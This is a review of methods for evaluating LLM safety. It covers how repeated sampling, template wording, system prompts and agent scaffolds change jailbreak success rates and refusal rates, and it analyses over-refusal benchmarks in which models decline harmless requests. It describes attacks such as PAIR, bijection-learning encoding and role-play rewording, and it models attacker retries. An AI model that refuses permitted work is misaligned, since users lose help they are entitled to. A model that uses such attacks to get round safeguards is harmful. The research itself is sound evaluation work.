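Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, borrows an idea from electronics, where engineers stress parts to make rare faults appear sooner. Broadwater tested four models on 90 risky prompts, five from each of 18 categories. A shallow test used three responses per prompt at a temperature of 0, as many benchmarks do, and a deep test used 100 per prompt at the same temperature.

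In the shallow test, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Google's Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the deep test, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of its responses and Gemma in 19.5%. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide differences in reliability.

The size of the difference depends on what counts as a failure. Broadwater's main definition includes incoherent text and answers that neither explicitly refuse nor give harmful help.

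| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers only | 1.3% | 5.4% | 4.2 |
| Also answers without an explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% | 11.4 |
| Also incoherent text | 7.8% | 19.5% | 2.5 |

Repetition alone probably does not explain the contrast between the two tests either. Extra runs make an average more precise, but they do not consistently raise or lower it. Under Broadwater's rule for converting the judge's labels into benchmark scores, GPT-OSS-20B scores about 0.92 on the deep test and Gemma about 0.88. Gemma's drop from 0.978 to 0.88 is too large to be chance, so the two tests probably scored responses differently. The deep test still shows that Gemma fails more often on these prompts, but it is weak evidence that a three-run average is misleading.

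Broadwater treats every response as an independent trial, but acknowledges that the true uncertainty is larger than calculated if the state of the server makes failures cluster.

### How much of the instability is scoring noise

Monteuuis and colleagues describe an attack with a reported ASR of 80% that produced a prompt which worked in only 5 of 10 reruns, even against the model it was optimised for. Both figures can be correct, because a typical attack keeps trying prompts until the judge reports a success, and the ASR counts whether the search succeeded at all. The prompt it keeps may have succeeded by luck, so its success rate will tend to fall when it is run again. The 5 out of 10 is a single example, and Monteuuis and colleagues do not say how typical it is.

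One study's main experiment tested four attacks on five open-weight models. Counting a jailbreak as successful only if the judge returned a harmful verdict ten times in a row lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 12 to 24 percentage points compared with a single verdict. For the PAIR attack, the ASR fell from 96% to 80%. With the judge's temperature at 0, the ASR did not fall in any configuration, so the whole drop came from variation in the judge's verdicts.

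The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how reliably a jailbreak prompt works on the model. Its precision is also unclear because the paper gives the number of test prompts as 10 in one place and 1,000 in another.

In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) ran small models at a temperature of 0, changed only how the server batched the requests (in batches of 1 to 32), and checked apparent label changes by hand. In the first study, on three models, the label changed under automated scoring for 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions, which suggested that batching disturbs refusals more than other behaviour.

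Kadadekar then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The other 46 (73%) were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal that the scorer no longer recognised. This correction lowers the flip rate to about 0.16%. A second study with 15 models found no general tendency for safety labels to change more than others. Its uncorrected flip rates ranged from 0% to 2.39%, and more flips went from compliance to refusal (159) than the other way (81).

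Rounding seems to cause the remaining flips. Kadadekar reran 55 of the prompts that had flipped, first with standard serving software and then with a setting that makes the arithmetic independent of the batch. The standard software produced 22 flips and the special setting produced none.

One person did the hand check, and the models in the first study had only 1 to 3 billion parameters. The 0.16% covers only batching at a temperature of 0, so it is not comparable to Larsen's 18% to 28%, which include random sampling at temperatures up to 1. Larsen's flip rates at a temperature of 0, which were 5% to 12%, are more comparable. If three-quarters of those flips were also scoring errors, the real rates would be about 1% to 3%, but nobody has checked them by hand.

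### Why the one-shot rate does not determine the best-of-*K* rate

Even a perfectly accurate one-shot ASR is not enough to predict the ASR when an attacker retries. Let θ be the chance that a single try succeeds on a particular request. The one-shot ASR is the average of θ over all requests, and the best-of-*K* ASR is the average of 1 − (1 − θ)ᴷ, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries. Extra tries make a big difference when θ = 1% but none when θ = 0 or θ = 100%, so the best-of-*K* ASR depends on how θ is spread across requests as well as on its average.

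*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this spread with a Beta distribution, a family of curves over the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its mean is α / (α + β). If α + β is large, most requests have a θ close to the mean, and if it is small, most have a θ near 0 or 1.

Averaging the chance that all *K* tries fail over a Beta distribution gives an exact formula:

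best-of-*K* ASR = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *K* − 1) / (α + β + *K* − 1)].

Each bracket is the chance that the next try fails, given that all the earlier ones failed. Later brackets are closer to 1, because a request on which 50 tries have failed is probably a hard one, and the next try is likely to fail too.

Two invented sets of requests both have a one-shot ASR of 10%. Set A has α = 1 and β = 9, so its requests have fairly similar values of θ. Only about 9% of them have a θ below 1%, and almost none have a θ above 50%. Set B has α = 0.1 and β = 0.9. About 62% of its requests have a θ below 1%, and about 8% have a θ above 50%.

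| Tries per request | ASR for set A | ASR for set B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 26% |
| 100 | 92% | 41% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 53% |

The two sets would look equally safe in a one-shot test, but an attacker with 100 tries succeeds on more than twice as many requests in set A. GPT-5.5's consistent responses in *DeflectBench* look more like set B. If harmful requests to recent models follow the same pattern, retrying helps attackers less than the one-shot rate alone would suggest.

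### Fitting the model and predicting large *K*

To estimate α and β, Feng and colleagues send each request a modest number of times, *m*, and count the successes, *s*. For any choice of α and β, the probability of seeing *s* successes is

P(*s*) = C(*m*, *s*) × B(*s* + α, *m* − *s* + β) / B(α, β),

where C(*m*, *s*) is the number of ways to arrange *s* successes among *m* tries and B is a standard mathematical function, the Beta function. A computer then searches for the α and β that make the counts for all the requests together most likely.

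The formula allows for chance differences between the observed proportion *s* / *m* and the true θ. With 10 tries, a request with a θ of 5% shows no successes about 60% of the time, and a method that took *s* / *m* as θ would record it as impossible to break.

When *K* is large, the share of requests that survive every try shrinks roughly in proportion to *K*^(−α). Ten times as many tries leaves a tenth of the survivors in set A, where α = 1, but 79% of them in set B, where α = 0.1. Feng and colleagues get their best predictions by starting from the best-of-*m* rate they have already measured:

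1 − ASR(*K*) ≈ (1 − ASR(*m*)) × (*m* / *K*)^α.

In set B, 59% of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries. The formula predicts that 59% × 0.1^0.1, or about 47%, will still not have succeeded after 1,000 tries, which matches the 53% success rate in the table.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using three attacks, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two judges. They made 10,000 tries per request in each of the 12 combinations, which gave them a true best-of-1,000 rate to compare their predictions with. Their predictions from only 100 tries per request were off by an average of 1.7 percentage points. Putting the raw proportions from 100 tries into the best-of-*K* formula gave an average error of 12 points, because any request with no success in those tries counted as unbreakable.

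The spread also explains why the better attack can depend on the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, a trained attack called ADV-LLM had a higher one-shot ASR than an attack that randomly scrambles the letters of the request (about 27% versus 15%, based on the fitted values). But α was 0.16 for ADV-LLM and 0.37 for scrambling, and scrambling was ahead by 15 tries.

### Where the model can go wrong

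The Beta curve fitted the data acceptably in 9 of the 12 combinations. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor fits to borderline test results or to too many requests with a success rate near 0 or 1.

The model also gives every request some chance of success, however small, so its predicted ASR always approaches 100% as *K* grows. Feng and colleagues propose a version in which a fixed share of requests is unbreakable. That share is hard to estimate because 100 tries are too few to distinguish a request with θ = 0 from one with θ = 1 in 10,000.

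A judge's false positives also add up as *K* grows, and the model would fit them as readily as real successes. Nguyen and colleagues face the same problem in their experiment, which asked Llama 2 each question 100 times. They suggest that safety training makes harmful answers rarer without ruling them out, but say that some of the extra successes may be incoherent text that the judge wrongly counted.

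The fitted α and β are also specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. Feng and colleagues generated a new attack prompt for each try, so θ is an average over the wordings that the attack tends to produce. Sending one fixed prompt 1,000 times may give a different curve.

### Why stable reruns can still mislead

Reruns hold the wording, scaffold and model version fixed, so even thousands of them cannot show how the rate would change if any of these were different. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the ethnonationalist claim in all 15 runs through its web interface, but the same model version gave it a score of 25 in every run through the API. GPT-5.2 Chat, the successor to GPT-5.1 Chat, did not refuse in any of its 20 runs.

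## Changing the wording and the template

Users and attackers can phrase the same request in many ways, but most tests cover only one or two. Researchers measure how much phrasing matters by changing only the words around the request while keeping its meaning, the model and the scaffold fixed.

### The best template and the others

Many attacks come with several templates and settings, but papers often report the attack success rate (ASR) for only one combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two additional measures. The Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM) expresses how far the best variant lies above the average one:

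VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

It is 0 if all variants succeed equally often and close to 1 if only one of many works. Union Coverage (UC) is the share of requests that at least one variant breaks:

UC = (requests on which at least one variant succeeds) / (all requests).

Maple and colleagues first tested PAIR, the attack in which a second model keeps revising the request. PAIR's creators released three templates for that second model. Maple and colleagues tested each template on 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, against two small open-weight models, with one, two and three rounds of revision. The table shows the attack success rates after three rounds.

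| Template | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 53% | 61% |
| Logical appeal | 55% | 64% |
| Appeal to authority | 69% | 75% |
| Mean of the three | 59% | 66.7% |
| At least one of the three (UC) | 88% | 93% |

The three templates' separate rates of 53%, 55% and 69% are not enough to calculate the combined rate of 88%. Given only those rates, the combined rate could be anywhere from 69%, if the weaker templates succeeded only where the best one did, to 100%. Calculating it requires results for each request, but papers that compare settings usually publish only the averages.

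The VSM was 0.425 for Mistral and 0.312 for Qwen across all nine combinations of template and number of rounds. Most of the spread comes from varying the number of rounds. With the number fixed at three, the VSM falls to about 0.14 for Mistral and 0.11 for Qwen.

The UC also mixes the effect of varying the template with the effect of having three tries instead of one. Maple and colleagues did not compare it with three runs of the same template. After one round on Mistral, the templates had ASRs of 19%, 17% and 24%, and a UC of 48%. If successes with the three templates were independent, the UC would be 1 − 0.81 × 0.83 × 0.76, or about 49%. The close match could mean that each template suits different requests, or that each success was largely luck.

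Their second attack, bijection learning, hides the request in a code. They tested 36 settings with one response per request in each.

| Model | Best ASR | Mean ASR | VSM | UC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 0.80 | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 0.86 | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | 2.7% | 0.84 | 43% |

The VSM depends heavily on which settings the researchers include. On Mistral, 20 of the 36 settings had an ASR of 2% or less. Leaving out those 20 would lower the VSM from 0.80 to about 0.56, although the attack would be just as strong.

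The UC is a best-of-36 rate, so a judge's false positives could add up and inflate it. That probably did not happen here, because the judge flagged none of Llama's 2,400 responses under 24 of the settings.

### Shifts and reorderings

A template can raise every model's ASR by a similar amount, or it can affect some models much more than others. Statisticians separate the two effects on the log-odds scale, where a rate *p* becomes the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*). For one model and one template,

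log-odds of success = overall level + model effect + template effect + interaction.

The interaction is whatever is specific to that pairing of model and template. If two models, A and B, receive the same template, the overall level and the template effect cancel out of the comparison:

difference = (model effect of A − model effect of B) + (interaction of A − interaction of B).

A pure shift therefore cannot change which model looks safer, however large it is, but an interaction can if it outweighs the difference between the models. Shifts still change the published rates and distort comparisons between papers that used different templates. They also look uneven in percentage points, since a shift that raises one model's rate from 50% to 73% raises another's from 2% to about 5%.

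Changing PAIR's template shifted the attack success rate (ASR) by similar amounts on Mistral and Qwen. After three rounds, the best template had an ASR 16 points above the worst on Mistral and 14 points above it on Qwen. The odds of a successful attack on Qwen were 1.3 to 1.5 times those on Mistral under each template, and Qwen was the more vulnerable model in all nine combinations of template and number of rounds.

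That ranking reversed under a different attack, bijection learning, where Mistral's ASR was at least as high as Qwen's in all 36 settings. Qwen3-0.6B is a very small model and may have been unable to follow the code, in which case its lower ASR does not mean it is safer.

Machado, Macedo and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations*, found reorderings from a much smaller change. They tested seven open-weight models, all released before 2025, on 520 harmful requests. Developers had aligned the models with different methods: supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers; reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers people rate highly; and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains directly on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers switched three parts of the prompt on and off: a system prompt asking for caution,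 a fixed instruction about how to begin the answer, and the attack itself.

MD-Judge scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers compared two versions of a prompt with the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the scores together and checks whether one version's scores rank higher than chance would explain. They rejected the hypothesis that a model's ASR stays the same when the prompt changes. Under one attack, the cautious system prompt lowered Llama 2's ASR from 31.2% to 22.1% but raised that of a Zephyr model trained by supervised fine-tuning from 92.9% to 96.2%. Both differences were statistically significant.

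The instruction about how to begin the answer had larger effects. The table shows the ASR for three of the models under an attack that applies emotional pressure, as scored by MD-Judge and a second judge, LlamaGuard.

| Model | MD-Judge, with instruction | MD-Judge, without | LlamaGuard, with instruction | LlamaGuard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 57% | 5% | 62% | 4% |
| Zephyr trained with DPO | 9% | 23% | 4% | 0.1% |
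| Mistral trained on written principles | 15% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 15% |

With the instruction, Vicuna is by far the most vulnerable of the three according to both judges. Without it, Zephyr is the most vulnerable according to MD-Judge, and Mistral according to LlamaGuard. The gaps are too large to be sampling error on 520 requests, so the instruction seems to change the models' ranking, but the new ranking depends on the judge. Machado and colleagues also saw LlamaGuard produce unusable verdicts in some runs.

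With the system prompt, the instruction and the Best-of-N attack all switched on, the DPO-trained Zephyr model has an ASR of 34% in one of the paper's comparisons and 85% in another, so something else must have differed between the runs. The paper's statistical tests compare either one model under two prompts or two models under the same prompt. Showing that an instruction reorders models requires testing whether it changed two models' scores by different amounts. Such tests are rare. Machado and colleagues found statistical tests of any kind in four of 40 papers that use ASRs.

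Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, offer a simple way to measure reorderings. They count the configurations in which model A scores higher (*N*₊) and those in which model B does (*N*₋), and calculate

flip rate = min(*N*₊, *N*₋) / (number of configurations).

The flip rate for a pair of models is 0 if neither ever overtakes the other and 0.5 if each leads half the time. The study tested three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on XSTest and four other benchmarks, using 48 configurations for most of the benchmarks. On XSTest, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared, and five still appeared when only the more standard configurations were kept. The configurations also differed in sampling settings, in the number of worked examples and in whether the model wrote an answer or the software compared fixed options, so wording alone may not have caused the changes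 in ranking.

The flip rate also doesn't reflect how large each lead is. Among Maple and colleagues' 36 bijection settings, Qwen had a higher ASR than Llama in six, by 16 to 39 points, and Llama had a higher ASR in five, by 2 to 5 points. The other 25 were ties, 24 at zero. The flip rate is 5/36, or 0.14, yet Llama is clearly the harder model to break with this attack.

Safety rankings seem to hold when the judge's instructions are reworded, as long as the models are far apart in safety. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), researchers scored the same responses from six models with 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. Some models in the middle changed places, but the safest and the least safe almost never did.

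### System prompts and refusals

A system prompt can change refusal rates more than any rewording of the request. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, measured how often 19 models refuse biology research questions, using the same short system prompt throughout. To check whether this prompt had determined the results, they sent 36 of the questions to five of the models under four other framings, repeating each question five times per framing. The table shows the refusal rates, each based on 180 responses.

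| Model | No system prompt | Model as careful researcher | User as accredited researcher | Told to refuse when in doubt | Range (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% | 5.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 83.3% | 87.2% | 80.6% | 6.7 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35.6% | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 15.0% | 7.8% | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.7% | 86.7 |

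Weidener and colleagues stress that Anthropic's models varied by at most 6.7 points across the four framings, while the others varied by 26.7 to 86.7. At one point they call all four framings neutral, but the last one instructs the model to refuse in doubtful cases, so a rise in refusals may only show that the model follows instructions. Without that framing, the range is 0 points for Mistral and Nova and 10.6 for DeepSeek, so Anthropic's models no longer stand out as stable.

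Anthropic's models refused every question about dangerous organisms or toxins under all four framings, so their refusal rates could vary only on the 12 questions about harmless human proteins. On those, Sonnet's refusal rate was 41.7% without a system prompt and 61.7% when the prompt described the user as an accredited researcher, though one might expect that description to reduce refusals. The evidence for this increase is weak because there were only 12 questions and the confidence intervals overlap.

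Most refusals from Anthropic's models were blocked responses from the company's API. Weidener and colleagues think a filter outside the model blocked them, which would explain why the system prompt barely affected refusals. If so, the stability is a property of Anthropic's service as a whole, and the models themselves might be more sensitive to framing.

The instruction to refuse when in doubt changed how the other models ranked by refusal rate. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1 refused more often than Nova Pro (15.0% against 0%). With the instruction, Nova refused far more often than DeepSeek (86.7% against 31.1%). Nova also overtook Sonnet, but that gap is small enough to be due to chance.

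These results depend on which of the judges' labels count as refusals. One of the three models on the judging panel labelled 58.1% of the responses as empty or off-topic, although many were long technical answers. Weidener and colleagues therefore stopped counting that label as a refusal in this experiment. If they had kept counting it, DeepSeek would have appeared to refuse 93.3% of the time without a system prompt and only 77.2% when told to refuse. Their correction seems right, but they made it after seeing the data.

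The size of a framing's effect can depend on the exact words, even when the effect is real. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that small models refuse more requests when a preface gives a legal reason for asking. The researchers paraphrased two of their prefaces, one about a lawyer and one about a supreme court, and tried them on 200 requests. Refusals stayed well above the level without a preface. Llama refused almost the same number with either wording (11 and 12 for the lawyer), but Apertus, another open-weight model, refused 34 requests with the original lawyer preface and 57 with the paraphrase.

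### Consistency across paraphrases

Two models can refuse equally often but differ in how consistently they treat rewordings of the same question. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025) studied this in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. They generated five paraphrases of each of 2,000 requests from existing over-refusal tests. They then kept only the paraphrases that were close in meaning but different in wording, which left about 10,000 prompts.

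For each prompt that a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had answered. They then scored how differently the model processed the refused prompt and each of these neighbours:

score = 0.4 × difference in word representations + 0.1 × difference in word probabilities + 0.5 × difference in perplexity.

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to the model. The Confusion Index is the average score over all refused prompts, the Confusion Rate is the share of refused prompts that score at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the scores.

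| Model | False refusal rate | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.1% |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.7% |

Mistral refused 499 prompts and Qwen 3 refused 500, so their global false refusal rates are almost the same. But about 204 of Mistral's refusals passed the confusion threshold, compared with two of Qwen's. Anonto and colleagues conclude that Qwen refuses more consistently.

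The hundredfold difference in the Confusion Rate exaggerates the contrast between the two models. Their average scores differ by only 0.067, but the threshold of 0.75 lies just above Mistral's average and well above Qwen's. The score is also hard to interpret, because it rises as the refused prompt and its neighbours become less alike to the model. Two almost identical prompts with opposite outcomes would score close to zero, even though they are the clearest possible contradiction. A more direct measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which the model answers some wordings and refuses others.

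Anonto and colleagues also report that Mistral's refusals were confused more often when the paraphrase looked safe (59.4%) than when it looked risky (27.8%). Judging by their counts, these are 19 of 32 refusals and 5 of 18, too few for a firm conclusion.

Wording may matter less in newer models. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) gave 16 open-weight models harmless text-labelling tasks in nine wordings, usually with a persona for the model to adopt. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the wording and persona did, and the wording and persona had less effect in later models than in early ones. On the task of rating offensive text, the false refusal rate was 87.4% for Llama 2 13B and 0.1% for Llama 3.2 3B. If a model almost never refuses, rewording has few refusals to change, so the drop in sensitivity may only reflect the drop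 in refusals. The newer generation of Gemma, however, refused more than the older one, and all 16 models predate 2025.

### Rewording requests that a model has refused

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, started with 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 had refused and 65 that GPT-4o had refused; both models are now old. Heverin reworded each request 25 times, using five families of changes such as giving the model a role or making the request hypothetical, and sorted the responses by hand into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

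| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded prompts refused | 94.7% | 95.6% |
| Partial compliance | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Full compliance | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| Original requests with at least one non-refusal | 31.8% | 27.7% |

The non-refusals were concentrated in a minority of requests. Of GPT-4.1's 66 requests, 21 (32%) had at least one non-refusal in 25 tries, with an average of about four each. If every request had the same 5.3% chance of a non-refusal on each try, about 74% would have had at least one.

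The type of output requested made more difference than the style of rewording. For GPT-4.1, 24.0% of reworded requests for ransomware text avoided refusal, compared with 9.3% for keylogger code and none for other malware code. GPT-4o showed the same pattern at lower rates. The style of rewording had a statistically significant but small effect, with a Cramér's V (a measure of association from 0 to 1) of 0.088 for GPT-4.1 and 0.079 for GPT-4o.

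Heverin concludes that tests with a single prompt systematically overestimate safety, but part of that result comes from the study's design. The model initially refused every request, so any variation could only make it look less safe. A sample that also included requests the model initially answered would probably show some changes towards refusal.

The experiment also has no control in which the original wording is sent 25 times. In Larsen's study, 18% to 28% of requests drew mixed responses over 20 runs without any rewording, so ordinary randomness could explain many of the non-refusals here. Some rewordings also asked for a general or conceptual description instead of the thing itself, and a model may reasonably answer that milder request.

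GPT-4o refused 0.9 percentage points more often than GPT-4.1. Even if all 3,274 responses were independent, which they are not, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

### Does only the best template matter?

Maple and colleagues think the strongest objection to their proposal is that attackers will use whichever template works best, so only that template's ASR matters. The objection holds for an attacker who knows the best template and uses nothing else. For severe harms, a low average ASR across templates is not very reassuring if one widely known template usually works.

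However, an attacker who can try every template to find the best one can also use the others on requests where the best one fails. On Mistral, this raises the share of requests broken with PAIR from 69% to 88%. The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on the mean, but it is also a reason to prefer UC to the best single ASR.

The best template's ASR is also biased upward if researchers choose the template and measure its ASR on the same requests. Suppose 36 template variants all have a true ASR of 50%, and researchers test each one independently on 100 requests. The highest of the 36 results will be about 60% on average, by chance. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the template on one set of requests and reporting its ASR on another.

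A published template may not be the best one, either. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), paraphrasing the main templates lowered the overall ASR for six of seven models on HarmBench requests but raised it on another collection, WildGuard. The researchers suggest that the results differ because paraphrasing WildGuard's long adversarial prompts changes the framing itself.

The mean is more useful when nobody is searching for the best wording. A person with a harmless question usually asks it once, in their own words, so the average over plausible wordings is the natural estimate of over-refusal. It also estimates the success of an attacker who copies a template without testing it first. Maple and colleagues imagine one attack with an ASR of 80% and a VSM of 0.8, and another with 50% and 0.2. The mean ASRs are 16% and 40%, so the first attack is stronger only for someone who can tune it.

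| Summary | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Best ASR | The risk from an attacker who knows the strongest template | Rises by chance as researchers test more variants |
| Union Coverage | The risk from an attacker who tries every variant | Rises with the number of tries and with judge errors |
| Mean ASR or refusal rate | Ordinary users, or attackers who cannot test templates first | Depends on which variants the researchers include |
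| VSM | Checking whether a reported ASR is typical of the attack | Is the same for a strong attack and a weak one |
| Rates for each model under each template | Checking whether a ranking of models holds | Needs many requests per template |

Only the last of these can show whether the order of the models changes between templates. One model can have a lower mean ASR than another but a higher best ASR, and ranking them by either number alone would hide the templates under which their order reverses.

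## Changing the scaffold around the model

A template adds words around a request, but a scaffold can also split the request up, send the pieces to the model separately and give the model tools. Researchers measure the effect by sending the same requests to a model with and without the scaffold, then comparing the jailbreak or refusal rates.

### A preregistered comparison

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models that were current in February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Llama 4. Gringras preregistered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data. Each model answered the same 2,617 questions in four configurations.

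| Configuration | What happens to a question |
|---|---|
| Direct | The model receives the question in a single call |
| ReAct | The model reasons in steps and can use a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search |
| Multi-agent | The model answers, a second copy of it criticises the answer, and the first may revise once |
| Map-reduce | One call splits the question into sub-questions, separate "worker" calls answer them, and a final call combines the results |

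The questions come from four benchmarks. BBQ (800 questions) tests for social bias, TruthfulQA (817) for belief in common misconceptions, and a third set (500) for sycophancy, agreeing with whatever opinion the user states. These three are multiple-choice, and a fixed rule scores them. The fourth (500) combines XSTest with OR-Bench, a collection of harmless questions that models often refuse. A model judge scores this set.

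Gringras analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses. The largest exclusion was 2,000 sycophancy responses that should have come from Gemini 3 Pro but came from the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Equivalence testing

In results pooled over models and benchmarks, direct prompting gave a safe response 75.9% of the time, ReAct 75.1%, multi-agent 75.0% and map-reduce 68.6%. Map-reduce was 7.3 points below direct prompting (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra failure for every 14 questions.

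The other two drops are small, but a small or non-significant difference does not by itself show that a scaffold is harmless, because the study might be too small to detect the harm. Equivalence testing instead requires evidence that the difference is smaller than a margin chosen in advance, here 2 points in either direction. The researcher runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the scaffold is worse by 2 points or more and the other to rule out that it is better by 2 points or more. Both tests succeed at the 5% level when the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

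That interval runs from −1.2 to −0.3 points for ReAct and from −1.4 to −0.3 for multi-agent, so both scaffolds count as equivalent to direct prompting. Both differences are also statistically significant, because a study with about 15,000 responses per configuration can detect differences too small to matter. The equivalence margin is a judgement. Gringras considers 2 points the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. With a margin of 1 point, neither scaffold would count as equivalent.

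The pooled result also hides differences between benchmarks. The table shows the change from direct prompting in points, with an asterisk marking results equivalent to direct prompting.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2* | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| Sycophancy | +0.3* | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6* | +4.1 | −19.4 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 | −0.5* | +6.7 |

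Only four of the 12 comparisons pass. The multi-agent scaffold is equivalent overall largely because its loss on BBQ offsets its gains elsewhere. ReAct passes on everything except refusals.

Part of the multi-agent loss on BBQ comes from extra caution. Some BBQ passages contain the answer, and for the rest the correct response is that the answer can't be determined. With the critic, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% on passages that contain the answer and rose from 96.8% to 98.6% on those that don't.

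### Refusals by model and scaffold

The refusal benchmark has 375 safe questions that a model should answer and 125 harmful ones that it should refuse. A model that answered everything would score 75%, and one that refused everything would score 25%. The scores below are estimated from Gringras's overall and multiple-choice results and should be right to within a point or two.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
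|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88% | 83% | 86% | 69% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 82% | 82% | 83% | 91% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 78% | 69% | 78% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 72% | 76% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 66% | 54% | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 54% | 54% | 69% |

Map-reduce raised the scores of five models and moved Opus from first place to joint last. Much of the improvement came from models refusing fewer safe questions. GPT-5.2, for example, refused 57.1% of them when prompted directly and 37.1% under map-reduce. But Llama 4 also refused fewer harmful questions, 83.2% instead of 94.4%, which means it answered about 14 more of the 125. Its combined score still rose by about 9 points, so Llama 4 would seem safer if judged by the score alone.

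An earlier version of the study scored refusals with keywords. On the same 11,622 responses, the keyword classifier and the model judge had a kappa of only 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gringras rechecked five exploratory findings and concluded that keyword scoring would have created, reversed or overstated four of them. On borderline questions, the keyword classifier shows a 14.2-point fall for DeepSeek, while the judge shows a 3.6-point rise. The keyword classifier also flags leaked information in 39.3% of the intermediate answers it checked, compared with 4.4% for the judge. Both methods found the fifth effect, a drop in over-refusal under map-reduce (15.3 points by keyword, 13.7 by judge).

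Gringras attributes the errors to long step-by-step reasoning, which the classifier mislabels as partial compliance. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, had a similar problem with a detector that reads only the opening of a reply. The detector's kappa with their model judge was 0.22 in one round of tests and 0.05 in another. Refusals are also hard to compare between chat and tool use, because a model in chat may say that it lacks the necessary tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts such a response as a refusal only if the model also objects that the request is harmful.

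### Specification curves

A specification curve repeats an analysis under many combinations of defensible choices and shows the results side by side, because a different choice might give a different answer. Gringras's main curve covers the 18 combinations of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models, and two ways of handling answers that the software could not read.

Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18 cases, with the odds of a safe response 0.51 to 0.73 times those under direct prompting. The multi-agent effect was much less stable. The multi-agent scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis, but significantly improved it in 74.2% of specifications in a wider exploratory curve that covers five models and varies nine choices.

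A specification curve tests only the choices researchers think to vary. In a side experiment with commercial agent software, a scoring bug treated the pronoun "I" as an answer letter and produced a 48-point gap between two products. The curve did not reveal the bug, which Gringras found by reading the responses. Correcting it cut the gap to 15 points.

### How map-reduce changes the test

In all 18 specifications, the map-reduce workers also receive only their own sub-questions, and the answer options usually get lost when the first call splits up the original question. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found signs of answer options in half of the inputs to the first call, but in only 8 of the 423 worker inputs. The final call gets the full question again, but has to choose an option using partial answers that were usually written without the options.

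To test whether this explains the drop, Gringras added the options to every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. Opus answered 189 correctly when prompted directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 under map-reduce with the options restored, which recovers 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral, 40% for GPT-5.2 and zero for Llama 4. The new prompts also told the workers to consider the options, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the missing options from that of the changed instructions.

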